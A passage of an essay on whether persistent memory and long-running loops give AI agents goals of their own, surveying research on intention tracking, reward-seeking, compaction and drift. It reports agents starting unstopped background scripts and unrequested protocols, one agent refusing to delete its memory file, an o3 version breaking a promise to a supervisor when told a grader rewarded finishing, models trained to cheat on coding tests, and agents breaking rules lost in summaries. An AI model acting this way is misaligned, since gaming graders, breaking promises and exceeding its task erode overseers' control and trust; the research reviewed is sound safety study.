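Ruling options out is harder with a plan file. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a design for an artificial agent with a filter that discards options that clash with its adopted plans before the agent spends effort weighing them. Under certain conditions, a separate override lets a clashing option through, and the agent then weighs it against the plan. A plan file has no such filter. If a language model reads the plan and an offer of cheap flour in the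 same prompt, it may weigh the offer on its merits every time, unless the harness has a filter that blocks orders to other mills.

A file can control an agent's conduct only if something opens it at the right moment. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an open responsibility as "work that remains due even when no agent is currently running". A timer and a file together can keep work due in this way.

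An agent also needs to know when to give up a plan. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal, and a hurried note may leave those conditions out. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, suggests reopening a plan whenever an option that conflicts with it is good enough on a single dimension that takes almost no effort to check, which for the bakery could be the price of a bag.

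Bratman also thinks a designer may reasonably make an artificial agent more stubborn about its plans than a person ought to be. In his view, a person who plainly sees that dropping a plan would be better, taking everything into account, should drop it, because keeping it would mean following a useful habit for its own sake. A designer can build in whichever strategy works best over the long run, even if that strategy makes no exception for obvious cases.

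### How a passing thought becomes a duty

Suppose that during the price dispute, the bakery agent decided to be polite to the mill until Friday's delivery was safe, but wrote down only that it should stay on good terms with the mill. In the next session, it reads this as a general instruction. It can't tell from the line why it was written or whether the baker wrote it. When a second mill offers cheaper flour, the agent declines and records that it did so to protect the relationship. In the session after that, it finds both the instruction and a record of having followed it, which suggests that the relationship was worth the higher price.

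*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found that AI assistants often turned what had worked for one task into a rule for all future tasks, and that the information they stored lost the context in which it applied. The assistants managed a fictional person's email, calendar and finances, and each could revise its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools after feedback on ordinary tasks. The researchers then switched off this ability and gave the assistants new tasks with risks such as leaking private details. The revised assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while paired assistants that could not revise themselves failed none. That contrast overstates the effect, because the researchers searched for tasks on which the two groups would differ. Across all the candidate tasks they tried during the search, the failure rates were 32% for the revised assistants and 24%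 for the others. The rules were about how to work, not what goals to pursue, but a stored note would have to become more general in the same way to turn into a lasting goal.

A record of past success can also mislead an agent. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents with accumulated memories came to exploit rules of thumb that were associated with earlier successes. They behaved unsafely in tests where the same models without memory never did. The change could be abrupt and follow a particular incident, so a single bad memory entry might be enough to cause it.

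Sometimes an agent's note is correct, but the agent acts on it at the wrong time. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share some slides after approval. A later discussion of revisions reminds the agent of the request, but it should still wait. The paper compares several memory systems on delayed tasks like this. With a Claude Haiku model, a general-purpose system called MemoryOS raised the hit rate from 48% to 60%, but it also raised false alarms from 58% to 84%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, false alarms rose less, from 22.5% to 30%.

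Bei and colleagues' system stores each intention with its objective, any condition for acting, the evidence behind it and a label, either "once" or "recurring". It retires a one-off intention as soon as the agent acts on it. With the Haiku model, it had a 64% hit rate with under 8% false alarms. Much of agents' tendency to treat notes as duties may therefore come from poor tracking of intentions, which developers can fix.

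In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks experimenting with agents that ran around the clock. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source harness that keeps memory and instructions in text files the agent can edit, and that prompts the agent every 30 minutes to follow a checklist file. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a timestamp up to date and check whether it had gone stale. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. In another trial, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days, and the two agents began designing a coordination protocol. The researcher had opened with a question about coordination but had not asked for a protocol.

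Yet Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely their agents gave themselves work. An agent could have put a to-do list in its checklist file and made progress on it day after day, but the agents hardly ever did. Even when told to act autonomously, they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. The scheduling software was buggy for part of the study, but even after the repairs, the researchers did not see agents keep and work through such lists without explicit instructions. This counts against the view, at least for the models of early 2026, since the agents had both memory and timers and still mostly waited for instructions.

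### The arithmetic of copying

Even a weak tendency could matter if the agent writes down the result. Suppose the thought of protecting the relationship with the mill arises afresh with probability 0.05 per session, independently of other sessions. Without memory, the chance that it arises in ten sessions in a row is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³.

Now suppose the agent has written it down and follows the note with probability 0.95 per session. The chance of ten in a row becomes

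0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The model is the same in both cases. The aim is stable because the line is copied from session to session. If somebody deleted the line, the thought would again appear in one session out of twenty, so memory-editing experiments are useful for testing the view.

Copying also changes how often the agent pursues the aim over a long deployment. Let w be the probability that the agent adds the note in a session where it is missing, and d the probability that the note is deleted in a session where it is present. In the long run, the note is in the file for a share w/(w + d) of all sessions. With w = 0.05 and d = 0.01, the note is present in 83% of all sessions and the agent follows it in about 79%, even though the agent adds it in only 5% of the sessions where it is missing. If the baker occasionally reads the file and deletes odd lines, raising d to 0.2, the note is present in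 only 20% of sessions.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that sessions are independent. Suppose instead that the thought comes up in every session at one bakery in twenty, where a touchy supplier writes every day, and never at the others. The average is still 0.05 per session, but the chance of ten in a row at a bakery picked at random rises from 10⁻¹³ to 0.05. A model with fixed weights in a steady situation can repeat itself without memory, and in that case a note adds little.

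The calculation also assumes that the model copies its note faithfully. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can gradually change the strength of a stored preference. If each rewriting kept the note's meaning with probability 0.9, the chance of the model acting on the original preference for ten sessions in a row would fall from 0.60 to about 0.21. The figure of 0.95 also assumes that the model treats its old note as something to act on, which is the assumption a sceptic would most want to dispute.

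### Whether memory needs a separate drive

Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *Artificial Id* that today's agents get their direction largely from outside the model, because the harness supplies the objectives, retries and stopping rules. Shkolnikov proposes adding an "artificial id", a component that adapts to consequences and decides whether the agent should continue, stop or change what it is doing, while the language model would work out how to carry out that decision. On this proposal, a memory file preserves an agent's state but does not give it a drive.

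Shkolnikov simulated a bacterium-like body in a virtual dish to show that such a drive can arise without general reasoning. A controller with only twenty adjustable numbers helps steer the body. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When it expires, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller takes over the same body. The controller never receives a reward or an instruction to approach food. In the version where sensing was useful, the evolved populations still spent 68% to 86% of the time near food, compared with 41% for the best constant push that ignored the sensors. Shkolnikov then swapped left and right in the food sensor. Populations that could no longer change steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of the time near it, while those that kept varying recovered to above 41% in all three runs.

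The frozen populations are rather like an agent with a faithfully copied note, because they kept a behaviour that had once worked and could not replace it when it stopped working. If having a goal of one's own includes being able to drop it when circumstances change, a file cannot provide that ability by itself, and Shkolnikov's argument has some merit.

But the experiment does not show that memory needs a separate drive to produce lasting aims. Shkolnikov did not connect the drive to a language model, and states that the results do not establish memory-dependent goals. Shkolnikov also accepts that an agent with a fixed model can become risky by accumulating memory. A language model can already do some of what the id is for, since it can read a note, judge that it no longer applies and delete it. And if pruning selects among an agent's notes, the results may be as unexpected as they were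 in one version of the dish, where Shkolnikov expected the body to steer by its senses but selection produced a constant backward push that happened to hold it near the food.

### When a note counts as a reason

A sceptic can still object that a note is only information until something in the model treats it as a reason to act. Bratman and colleagues make a similar distinction in their agent design, which separates a library of plans the agent knows about, classed with its beliefs, from the plans it has adopted. Someone can know a recipe for soup without intending to make it. A line in a memory file looks like a plan in the library, so if the model acts on it, something else must have turned it into an adopted plan. The sceptic would say this was either the training that taught the model to follow instructions or the harness. For example, OpenClaw's checklist has its effect because an automatic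 message instructs the agent to follow it.

The sceptic is probably right about where the note's force comes from, but may be setting too high a standard. Bratman does not think that human intentions have independent force either. They provide what he calls framework reasons, which shape what it is rational to decide, but their weight ultimately depends on how well the whole planning system satisfies the person's desires. If getting its force from something else disqualified a note, it would disqualify human plans too. A better test is whether the agent treats the note as a plan it has adopted, by looking for ways to carry it out, ruling out conflicting options and keeping to it under mild pressure. An agent could do all this with a note that nobody assigned, even if its readiness to follow notes came from training.

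Researchers may become able to check inside a model whether it has adopted a plan in its notes or treats it only as a record. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for an internal state that encodes a subgoal while a model writes code. When researchers insert this state into a separate run with a different request, it can reveal the model's future actions in many situations. If a similar state appeared when a model read one line of its notes but not another, researchers could use it to tell plans from records. However, a note from last month is a harder case than a subgoal in code.

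In one episode described by Shapira and colleagues, an agent named Ash held firmly to one position but quickly gave up another. Ash had published a researcher's name without consent, and the researcher pressed it for one concession after another. Ash removed names from its memory and agreed to leave the server, but it refused to delete its whole memory file, even when another agent argued that wiping its memory would not end its identity. After Ash had spent more than an hour promising to leave, its owner wrote that this was Ash's server, and Ash immediately agreed to stay.

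## The view that goals come from training and instructions

Ash's change of mind makes sense if the agent had no settled aim to leave or stay, and training had taught the model to give its owner's words more weight than other people's. According to the deflationary view, agents in general get their goals from training and instructions, and memory and the agent loop only carry those goals from one call to the next.

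### The argument from fixed weights

Write θ for a model's weights, x for the whole prompt of one call and y for the text that comes back. The model draws y from a probability distribution π that depends on x and θ. The harness, H, then builds the next prompt from the old prompt, the output and any tool result r:

y(t) ~ π(x(t), θ)

x(t+1) = H(x(t), y(t), r(t))

The model's weights are the same on the first call and the ten-thousandth. If the bakery agent was timid with the mill in January and bargains hard in May, the weights can't explain the difference, so it must come from the prompts or from chance in the sampling. The harness affects the model only by determining what it reads next.

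Somebody could check this by saving a prompt from January and sending it again in May. The model would produce the same range of replies as before. The same test wouldn't work on an employee, who would remember the first request.

"Text" here has to include everything in the prompt, even the encrypted item that Codex carries over when it compacts its context. The argument fails for an agent whose memory works by fine-tuning, since its weights change. For other agents it seems sound, but it establishes only where a goal must be. Anyone who thinks the loop adds no goal also has to explain how text can make a model act as if it had one, and what training leaves in the weights.

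### Playing a character with a goal

In *Simulators*, published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, janus observed that GPT models do not seem to be agents overall, although a suitable prompt can make them behave in goal-directed ways. A model trained only to predict text learns to continue a pirate's monologue and a shopping list equally well. If the pirate wants treasure, the continuation will probably have him look for it. Janus calls the model a simulator and the things it simulates simulacra, only some of which are agents. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a hungry fox and a rock but do not share the fox's goal of finding food.

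In *Janus' Simulators*, Alexander retells a case in which a user got a dumb answer, asked how a super-smart AI would answer the question, and got a smart one. On this account, the model was continuing a text both times, and the second text had a cleverer character in it. An agent running in a loop would likewise be continuing a long text, with a diligent employee as its main character. It would keep the shelves full because the opening instruction describes an employee who does, and it would behave differently if given a different instruction.

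Developers now train models beyond text prediction. Training on human preferences rewards good answers until, as Alexander puts it, the model only ever simulates one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. This character brings some aims, such as being useful, to every conversation, however it opens. Developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks, which rewards results such as code that passes its tests. This pushes the model towards endings that score well, whereas a pure text predictor favours an ending only because it is likely. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* warns that the assistant character may not stay stable under this pressure.

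A critic of the deflationary view can also use the comparison with physics. A fox hunts all its life, even though the laws of physics that govern it have no goals. Similarly, a character might keep its goals for months, even though the underlying model has none, if a memory file preserves enough of the character between sessions. The character's actions can have real effects, as when a simulated employee's order for flour brings a real delivery.

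### What reinforcement learning can leave in the weights

A tendency in a model's weights persists without memory, because every call starts from the same weights. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model may learn to do what the developer intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the latter reward-seeking and gives an example from a late training version of OpenAI's o3 model. When a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model returned 4.

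Reward-seeking is hard to measure because graders mostly reward what developers want, so a model that seeks reward usually behaves like one that doesn't. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of generated fictional articles, memos and transcripts describing, for example, how OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to one style of Python code. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

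If the model then switched to the grader's style, that would still be ambiguous, because a helpful model might infer that users like the style too. The documents therefore also described another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that preferred the opposite. A second copy of the model got documents with the two preferences swapped. If f is the style, G the grader and D the other party, the measure is

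gap = rate of f (when G prefers f and D prefers not-f) − rate of f (when G prefers not-f and D prefers f).

The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both parties, 100 percentage points for one that always followed the grader, and −100 for one that always followed the other party.

The researchers did this at four stages of one o3 training run, which included no safety training. They used three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and four parties, one of which was a fictional EU regulation that served as a control. Covering each style choice for all six pairs of parties, in both directions, took 36 fine-tuned models per stage. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, though the rise was clearer on some tests than on others. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely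 that later versions were just more responsive to anything they had read.

The results on honesty are more worrying than those on quotation marks. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then can't finish its task without that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often two versions of o3 broke the promise.

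| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. It largely stopped breaking them when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

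Højmark and colleagues checked their method on two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one point of style, the first model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The second model's gap was 15 points, compared with 2. The method did worse on a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

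The evidence for growth over time comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On December 4, 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Both results could be correct, since training runs differ a lot in tasks and length. It seems that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but does not always do so.

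These results support the deflationary view, because a reward-seeking model could look for a grader as readily in session 400 as in session 1, without any saved notes. They also show that training can produce goals nobody wanted. OpenAI's developers did not intend to make a model whose honesty depends on its score. Someone can therefore consistently deny that memory creates goals and still accept that agents have goals nobody assigned.

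### How training spreads a trait that nobody rewarded

A grader can reinforce a habit of thinking about graders without ever giving points for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how by way of the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows some trait, and T the average score over all the answers the model might give. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor ω, which averages 1. If each answer keeps its score, the average changes by

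ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

A trait becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to be the ones that training makes more likely, whether or not the trait caused the reward. Traits measured inside the model require a second term, because the same answer can get a different score for the trait after the weights change.

Say a model begins a quarter of its attempts by working out what the grader will check. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time and the others 40%, so half of all attempts succeed. One training step makes every success 1.2 times as likely and every failure 0.8 times as likely. The share of attempts that begin with the grader is now

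0.25 × (0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.28.

If both kinds of attempt had succeeded equally often, the share would have stayed at 0.25. Training also could not have made the model begin this way more often if it had never done so at all.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from the user, and only correct answers earned a reward. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely predicted how this tendency grew.

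*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to give researchers numbers for comparing and testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If 1,000 training steps all use one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can be reinforced in all 1,000. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such trick is reinforced in only ten, but a habit that helps on every task, such as reward-seeking, can still be reinforced in all 1,000. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before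 it overtakes the task-specific tricks, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate. This assumes that reward-seeking scores better than those tricks to begin with and carries over well between tasks, and either assumption could be false for a real model.

This hypothesis matters for always-on agents because developers who want an agent that can do any office job will presumably train it on many kinds of work. But other habits, such as reading instructions carefully, also help with every kind of work. OpenAI found that training models on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and fairness, led to improvements that extended beyond the training domains and held up under adversarial pressure. More varied training might therefore spread good general habits as readily as bad ones, depending on what the graders reward.

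Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to think models are more likely to simply seek reward than to have hidden long-term plans. A model that seeks reward only to serve a long-term goal needs extra reasoning to decide when seeking reward is worthwhile. If the model never uses that reasoning in training, it may lose it and just seek reward.

### A fixed rule with something to write on

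The argument from fixed weights is weaker than it seems, because a fixed set of rules with writable storage can do things that the rules alone can't. The standard example is the machine Alan Turing described in 1936, which has a finite set of rules that never change and an unlimited tape that it can read and write. Checking whether a string of brackets closes properly requires tracking how many are still open. Without the tape, a machine with 50 internal states can distinguish at most 50 counts, so it can't check strings that are nested too deeply. The tape lets it keep a tally of any length.

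Some controls are universal, meaning they will carry out any program written on the tape, so you can predict almost nothing about what they will do from their rules alone. In 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans showed that a language model with unchanged weights can simulate a machine with a universal control if software gives the model an external memory.

Suppose a bakery uses an agent to place its daily flour order with one of two mills that charge the same prices. The agent has one rule: order from the mill named in its memory file, and if the file is empty, pick a mill at random and write down its name. If somebody wipes the file every night, each mill gets about half the orders, and the chance that ten in a row go to the same mill is 1 in 512. If nobody wipes it, every order goes to the mill picked on the first day. After years of this, the agent would look loyal to that mill,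 even though neither its rule nor the baker's instructions mention the mill.

A defender of the deflationary view can correctly reply that the agent's loyalty to the mill is in the text, and that its readiness to follow the text is in the weights. The example is consistent with the claim that goals lie in the weights or the text, but only because "the text" includes what the agent itself wrote. The stronger claim, that training and instructions supply all the goals, does not follow, because the agent's choice of mill arose by chance and lasted because of its memory.

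Training might also create tendencies that appear only in particular contexts. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing models by the computations that influence their actions, which particular contexts can activate. A pattern of protecting relationships, for example, might stay inactive until a prompt contains months of friendly e-mails. Long operation would then activate a tendency that training had already created, and a short test before release could easily miss it.

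### Who wrote the text, and why the model obeys it

The dispute over whether memory gives agents goals of their own depends on who wrote the lines in the prompt that affect what the agent does, and why the model obeys them. If the baker wrote "keep 40 bags", the agent is pursuing an assigned goal, however many sessions it runs. When the harness re-prompts the agent, the pressure to finish the task comes from whoever built the harness. If a mill slipped "always buy from us" into an e-mail and the agent complied, it would be serving the mill. It is harder to say whose goal the agent is pursuing when it follows a note it wrote itself.

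Even if the agent wrote the note itself, the goal may have come from somebody else's wish or a tendency from training. To find out, a researcher could start 100 copies of the agent with the same model, the same instructions and an empty memory file. If 95 of them, in different kinds of bakeries, came to protect their first supplier, the tendency would probably be in the weights. If copies in the same bakery split evenly between two mills, chance would be the likelier explanation. If they sided with whichever mill sent friendlier e-mails, the mills would be shaping the goal.

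Deleting the file would do little about a tendency in the weights, because a later session would probably write the same note again. It would remove a preference that began by chance, although the agent might soon settle on another.

Models may also follow their notes for different reasons. Training teaches them to follow instructions, and a line in a memory file looks much like an instruction. A model that followed the line only for this reason might stop if it learned that no person wrote it. A model that seeks reward might follow the same line because it expected a grader to check for consistency, and ignore it if it thought nobody was grading.

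Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to tell these apart. They could train two copies of a model to believe opposite things about who writes the notes, or about whether a grader rewards following them, and then compare how the copies behave. If both followed the notes, the simplest explanation would be a general habit of obeying text. Memory would then matter mainly because it lets the agent write some of the text it obeys.

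## The view that long operation weakens goals

If an agent's goals depend partly on the text it reads, anything that damages or buries that text can weaken them, and a long run offers many chances for that. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance of 100 right steps in a row is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

and the chance of 500 is below 1%. Some people therefore expect an agent that runs for months to lose its way, however clearly someone stated the goal at the start.

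Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. A gain in accuracy that barely shows on a short test can therefore make a job ten times as long feasible.

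Both calculations treat every mistake as final, but an agent that gets distracted from its task one day may return to it the next. Suppose an agent has a probability a = 0.01 of leaving its goal at each step while it is pursuing it, and a probability b = 0.09 of returning at each step after it has left. In the long run, it spends b/(a + b) = 90% of its steps pursuing the goal, and an average lapse lasts about 11 steps. If it never returns (b = 0), the long-run share is zero.

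| Steps taken | On goal, no return | On goal, return 0.01 | On goal, return 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| 50 | 61% | 68% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 90% |
| 500 | under 1% | 50% | 90% |

The three agents make new errors at the same rate and look almost identical after ten steps, so a short test would barely distinguish them. On the cybernetic view, feedback keeps the return rate high. Showing that long operation weakens goals would require evidence that errors lead to more errors, or that agents lose the information they need to return to their goal. There is some evidence of both.

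### Models that copy their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a long plan when there was nothing to work out. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, kept its total correct through turn 15 in fewer than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so the simple calculation with a fixed accuracy of 99% was too optimistic for these models.

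To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. A likely reason is that the models are trained to predict text, and a page of wrong sums is likely to be followed by another wrong sum. In terms of the recovery model, each lapse makes the next one more likely.

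The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 did not fall even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Removing their earlier reasoning from the prompt may also have helped, because they then worked out each turn afresh. Showing a non-reasoning model only the most recent turns helped too, but telling models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results.

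Self-conditioning in this simple form is probably a smaller problem now that developers mostly build agents on reasoning models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn and get the total right at least 80% of the time, which by the formula is about one error in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues present the failures as facts about the models of the time, which training might change. They also read annotated records of failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through useless results. But people can often disagree about which steps in tasks like these were mistakes.

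In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested recovery more directly, using a small Qwen3 model that did not reason. The model processed a ledger of 400 records and wrote down how many it had seen. Left alone, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count in one of the model's answers by ten, somewhere after step 100. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

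In this experiment, the same model therefore had a return rate close to zero without the reminder and close to one with it. Reminders can also do harm. When Serval repeated the full ledger rules before every message, the model made errors in spotting repeated records within 25 steps in every run. A block of irrelevant text before each message made the count fail in all 20 runs. If this holds for larger models, a reminder that restates one exact fact, such as "the minimum is 50 bags", could be safer than one that repeats all the instructions.

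### What summaries leave out

Removing old text protects a model from its earlier mistakes, but it can also remove the instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied compaction in long tasks with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: it could not copy the original, access the internet, or build on or wrap the original. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

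The agents' scores hardly fell. For the two models with context windows of a million tokens, results were about the same whether the harness compacted after 160,000 tokens or 380,000. But on one benchmark, early compaction lowered the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, from about 0.60 to 0.38. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover most of what a summary omits by rereading its own files, but not the rules, which were only in the opening message. In records of real programming sessions, summaries lost instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they lost descriptions of what to build.

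Long operation may remove the limits on a goal without weakening the goal itself. An agent told to build a program without copying may keep "build a program" through ten compactions but lose "without copying". It would then pursue its objective as well as ever but with fewer limits, which is worse for safety than if it stopped pursuing the task.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule once it is missing from their context. The agents received a rule, such as never sending e-mail outside the company, did some ordinary work, and then got a request that would break the rule. None of seven models broke it with the full history in view. After the history was compacted once into a summary, they broke it in 30% of cases, but never when the summary kept the rule. In a further test, one model broke the rule in 60% of runs when its summary omitted the rule, and in none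 when Chen put it back into the same summary.

Chen also had one model act on summaries written by another. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs using its own summaries and in 53% using DeepSeek's, so it had seemed steady mostly because it wrote better summaries. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which exaggerates the problem, since violations were much rarer with a budget of 300 words than with 15.

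The effect also depended on where the rule was stored. Rules in the system prompt were unaffected, because the harness does not compact the system prompt. Violations of arbitrary company policies rose by 50 percentage points, but violations of norms that models mostly learn in training, such as not disclosing private data, rose by only 6 points. This fits the deflationary view fairly well, since goals in the weights survive compaction and goals in the text survive if the text is kept.

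Summaries can also add things that were not in the history. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 compaction prompts used by agent systems and finds that most call for decisions and next steps. The model that writes the summary may then make up a plan, which the agent cannot later tell from a fact it had established. If a summary of the price dispute ended with "next: sign a yearly contract with the mill", the agent might well sign it, though neither it nor the baker had decided to. The paper proposes checking each entry against the full history before discarding that history, and deleting anything unsupported.

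### When the facts have changed

An agent can have the right information in front of it and still act on an older version. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this state drift in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* They asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about long series of conversations. The prompt contained all the necessary evidence, so better search would not have prevented the model's errors. It got 36 questions wrong, and AI judges attributed 16 of those errors (44%) to state drift. Human annotators blamed state drift less often, so the true share is probably lower.

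Some of the hardest cases arise when one figure depends on another. Say the bakery agent calculated in May that it should order 60 bags at a time, because the minimum was 40. If the baker then raises the minimum to 50, the agent may correctly report the new minimum when asked but keep ordering 60 bags, because nothing prompted it to redo the calculation.

Fan and colleagues built a test of 234 scenarios with such changes, and a memory system that records which facts depend on which. When one fact replaces another, the system marks the old one as inactive and flags everything derived from it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system reached an accuracy of 0.363, compared with 0.205 for the best other method, but most answers were still wrong. Reasoning, which eliminated self-conditioning, did not help here. On 50 of the earlier questions, turning it on lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 76%,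 a difference that could be chance.

Another remedy is to let old memories fade. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* describes a rule that gives each memory the weight

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ),

where t is the time since the agent last retrieved it, and η and κ set how fast it fades. The harness discards memories whose weight falls below a threshold. With η = 30 days and κ = 1, a note that the agent hasn't used for 60 days keeps about 14% of its weight. This would clear out last spring's flour prices. It could equally clear out an instruction that matters once a year, such as cancelling deliveries for the August holiday.

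### Failing consistently or at random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach the question by running the same task many times. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. Suppose an agent should stock 40 bags. An agent that always stocks 50 has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its average squared error is 100. An agent that stocks 30 or 50 with equal chance averages 40, so it has no bias and a variance of 100, and its average squared error is also 100. The first seems to pursue the wrong goal, while the second seems to have no settled goal. Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

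They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires. In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which could have explained this, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were equally or less consistent.

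Hägele and colleagues did not test what causes this, but they point out that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it. For example, if every step adds a random deviation with variance 1, the total variance after 100 steps is 100. If the agent also removes a tenth of its accumulated deviation at each step, the variance never exceeds about 5.3, however long it runs. Averaging several attempts also reduces variance, and with o4-mini it did so in proportion to the number of attempts. But an agent can't average several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as sending an e-mail.

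RobertM sharply criticized the paper in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), arguing that its measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it was hardly ever wrong. RobertM also objected that a small model that misses the target because it lacks skill shows bias without pursuing a different goal, but accepted that the paper could honestly have reported that incoherence rises with task length. In the comments on that post, one of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, which was whether separate attempts go wrong in the same way. Another author maintained that a model whose rare errors are random is safer than one whose errors are all in the same direction.

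That reply is less reassuring for an agent with persistent memory. Taken together, a hundred copies of the agent that stays loyal to a randomly chosen mill would seem to choose by chance, and they would score as highly incoherent if one of the mills were the right answer, even though each copy has a perfectly stable preference. Once an agent can record what it happened to do first, variation between runs is weak evidence about stability within a run.

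*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding on length. Longer reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible, so longer attempts might vary more because of the questions, whichever model is answering. This seems a good objection to the multiple-choice results. Whether it explains the software repair results is less clear, though a longer series of edits also leaves more room for attempts to differ. Hägele and colleagues still regard the link with length as their most robust finding, but they acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer and so cannot easily measure open-ended or hidden goals. The models they tested date from the first half of 2025, and the effect could be quite different in current ones.

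### Failures of ability and loss of the goal

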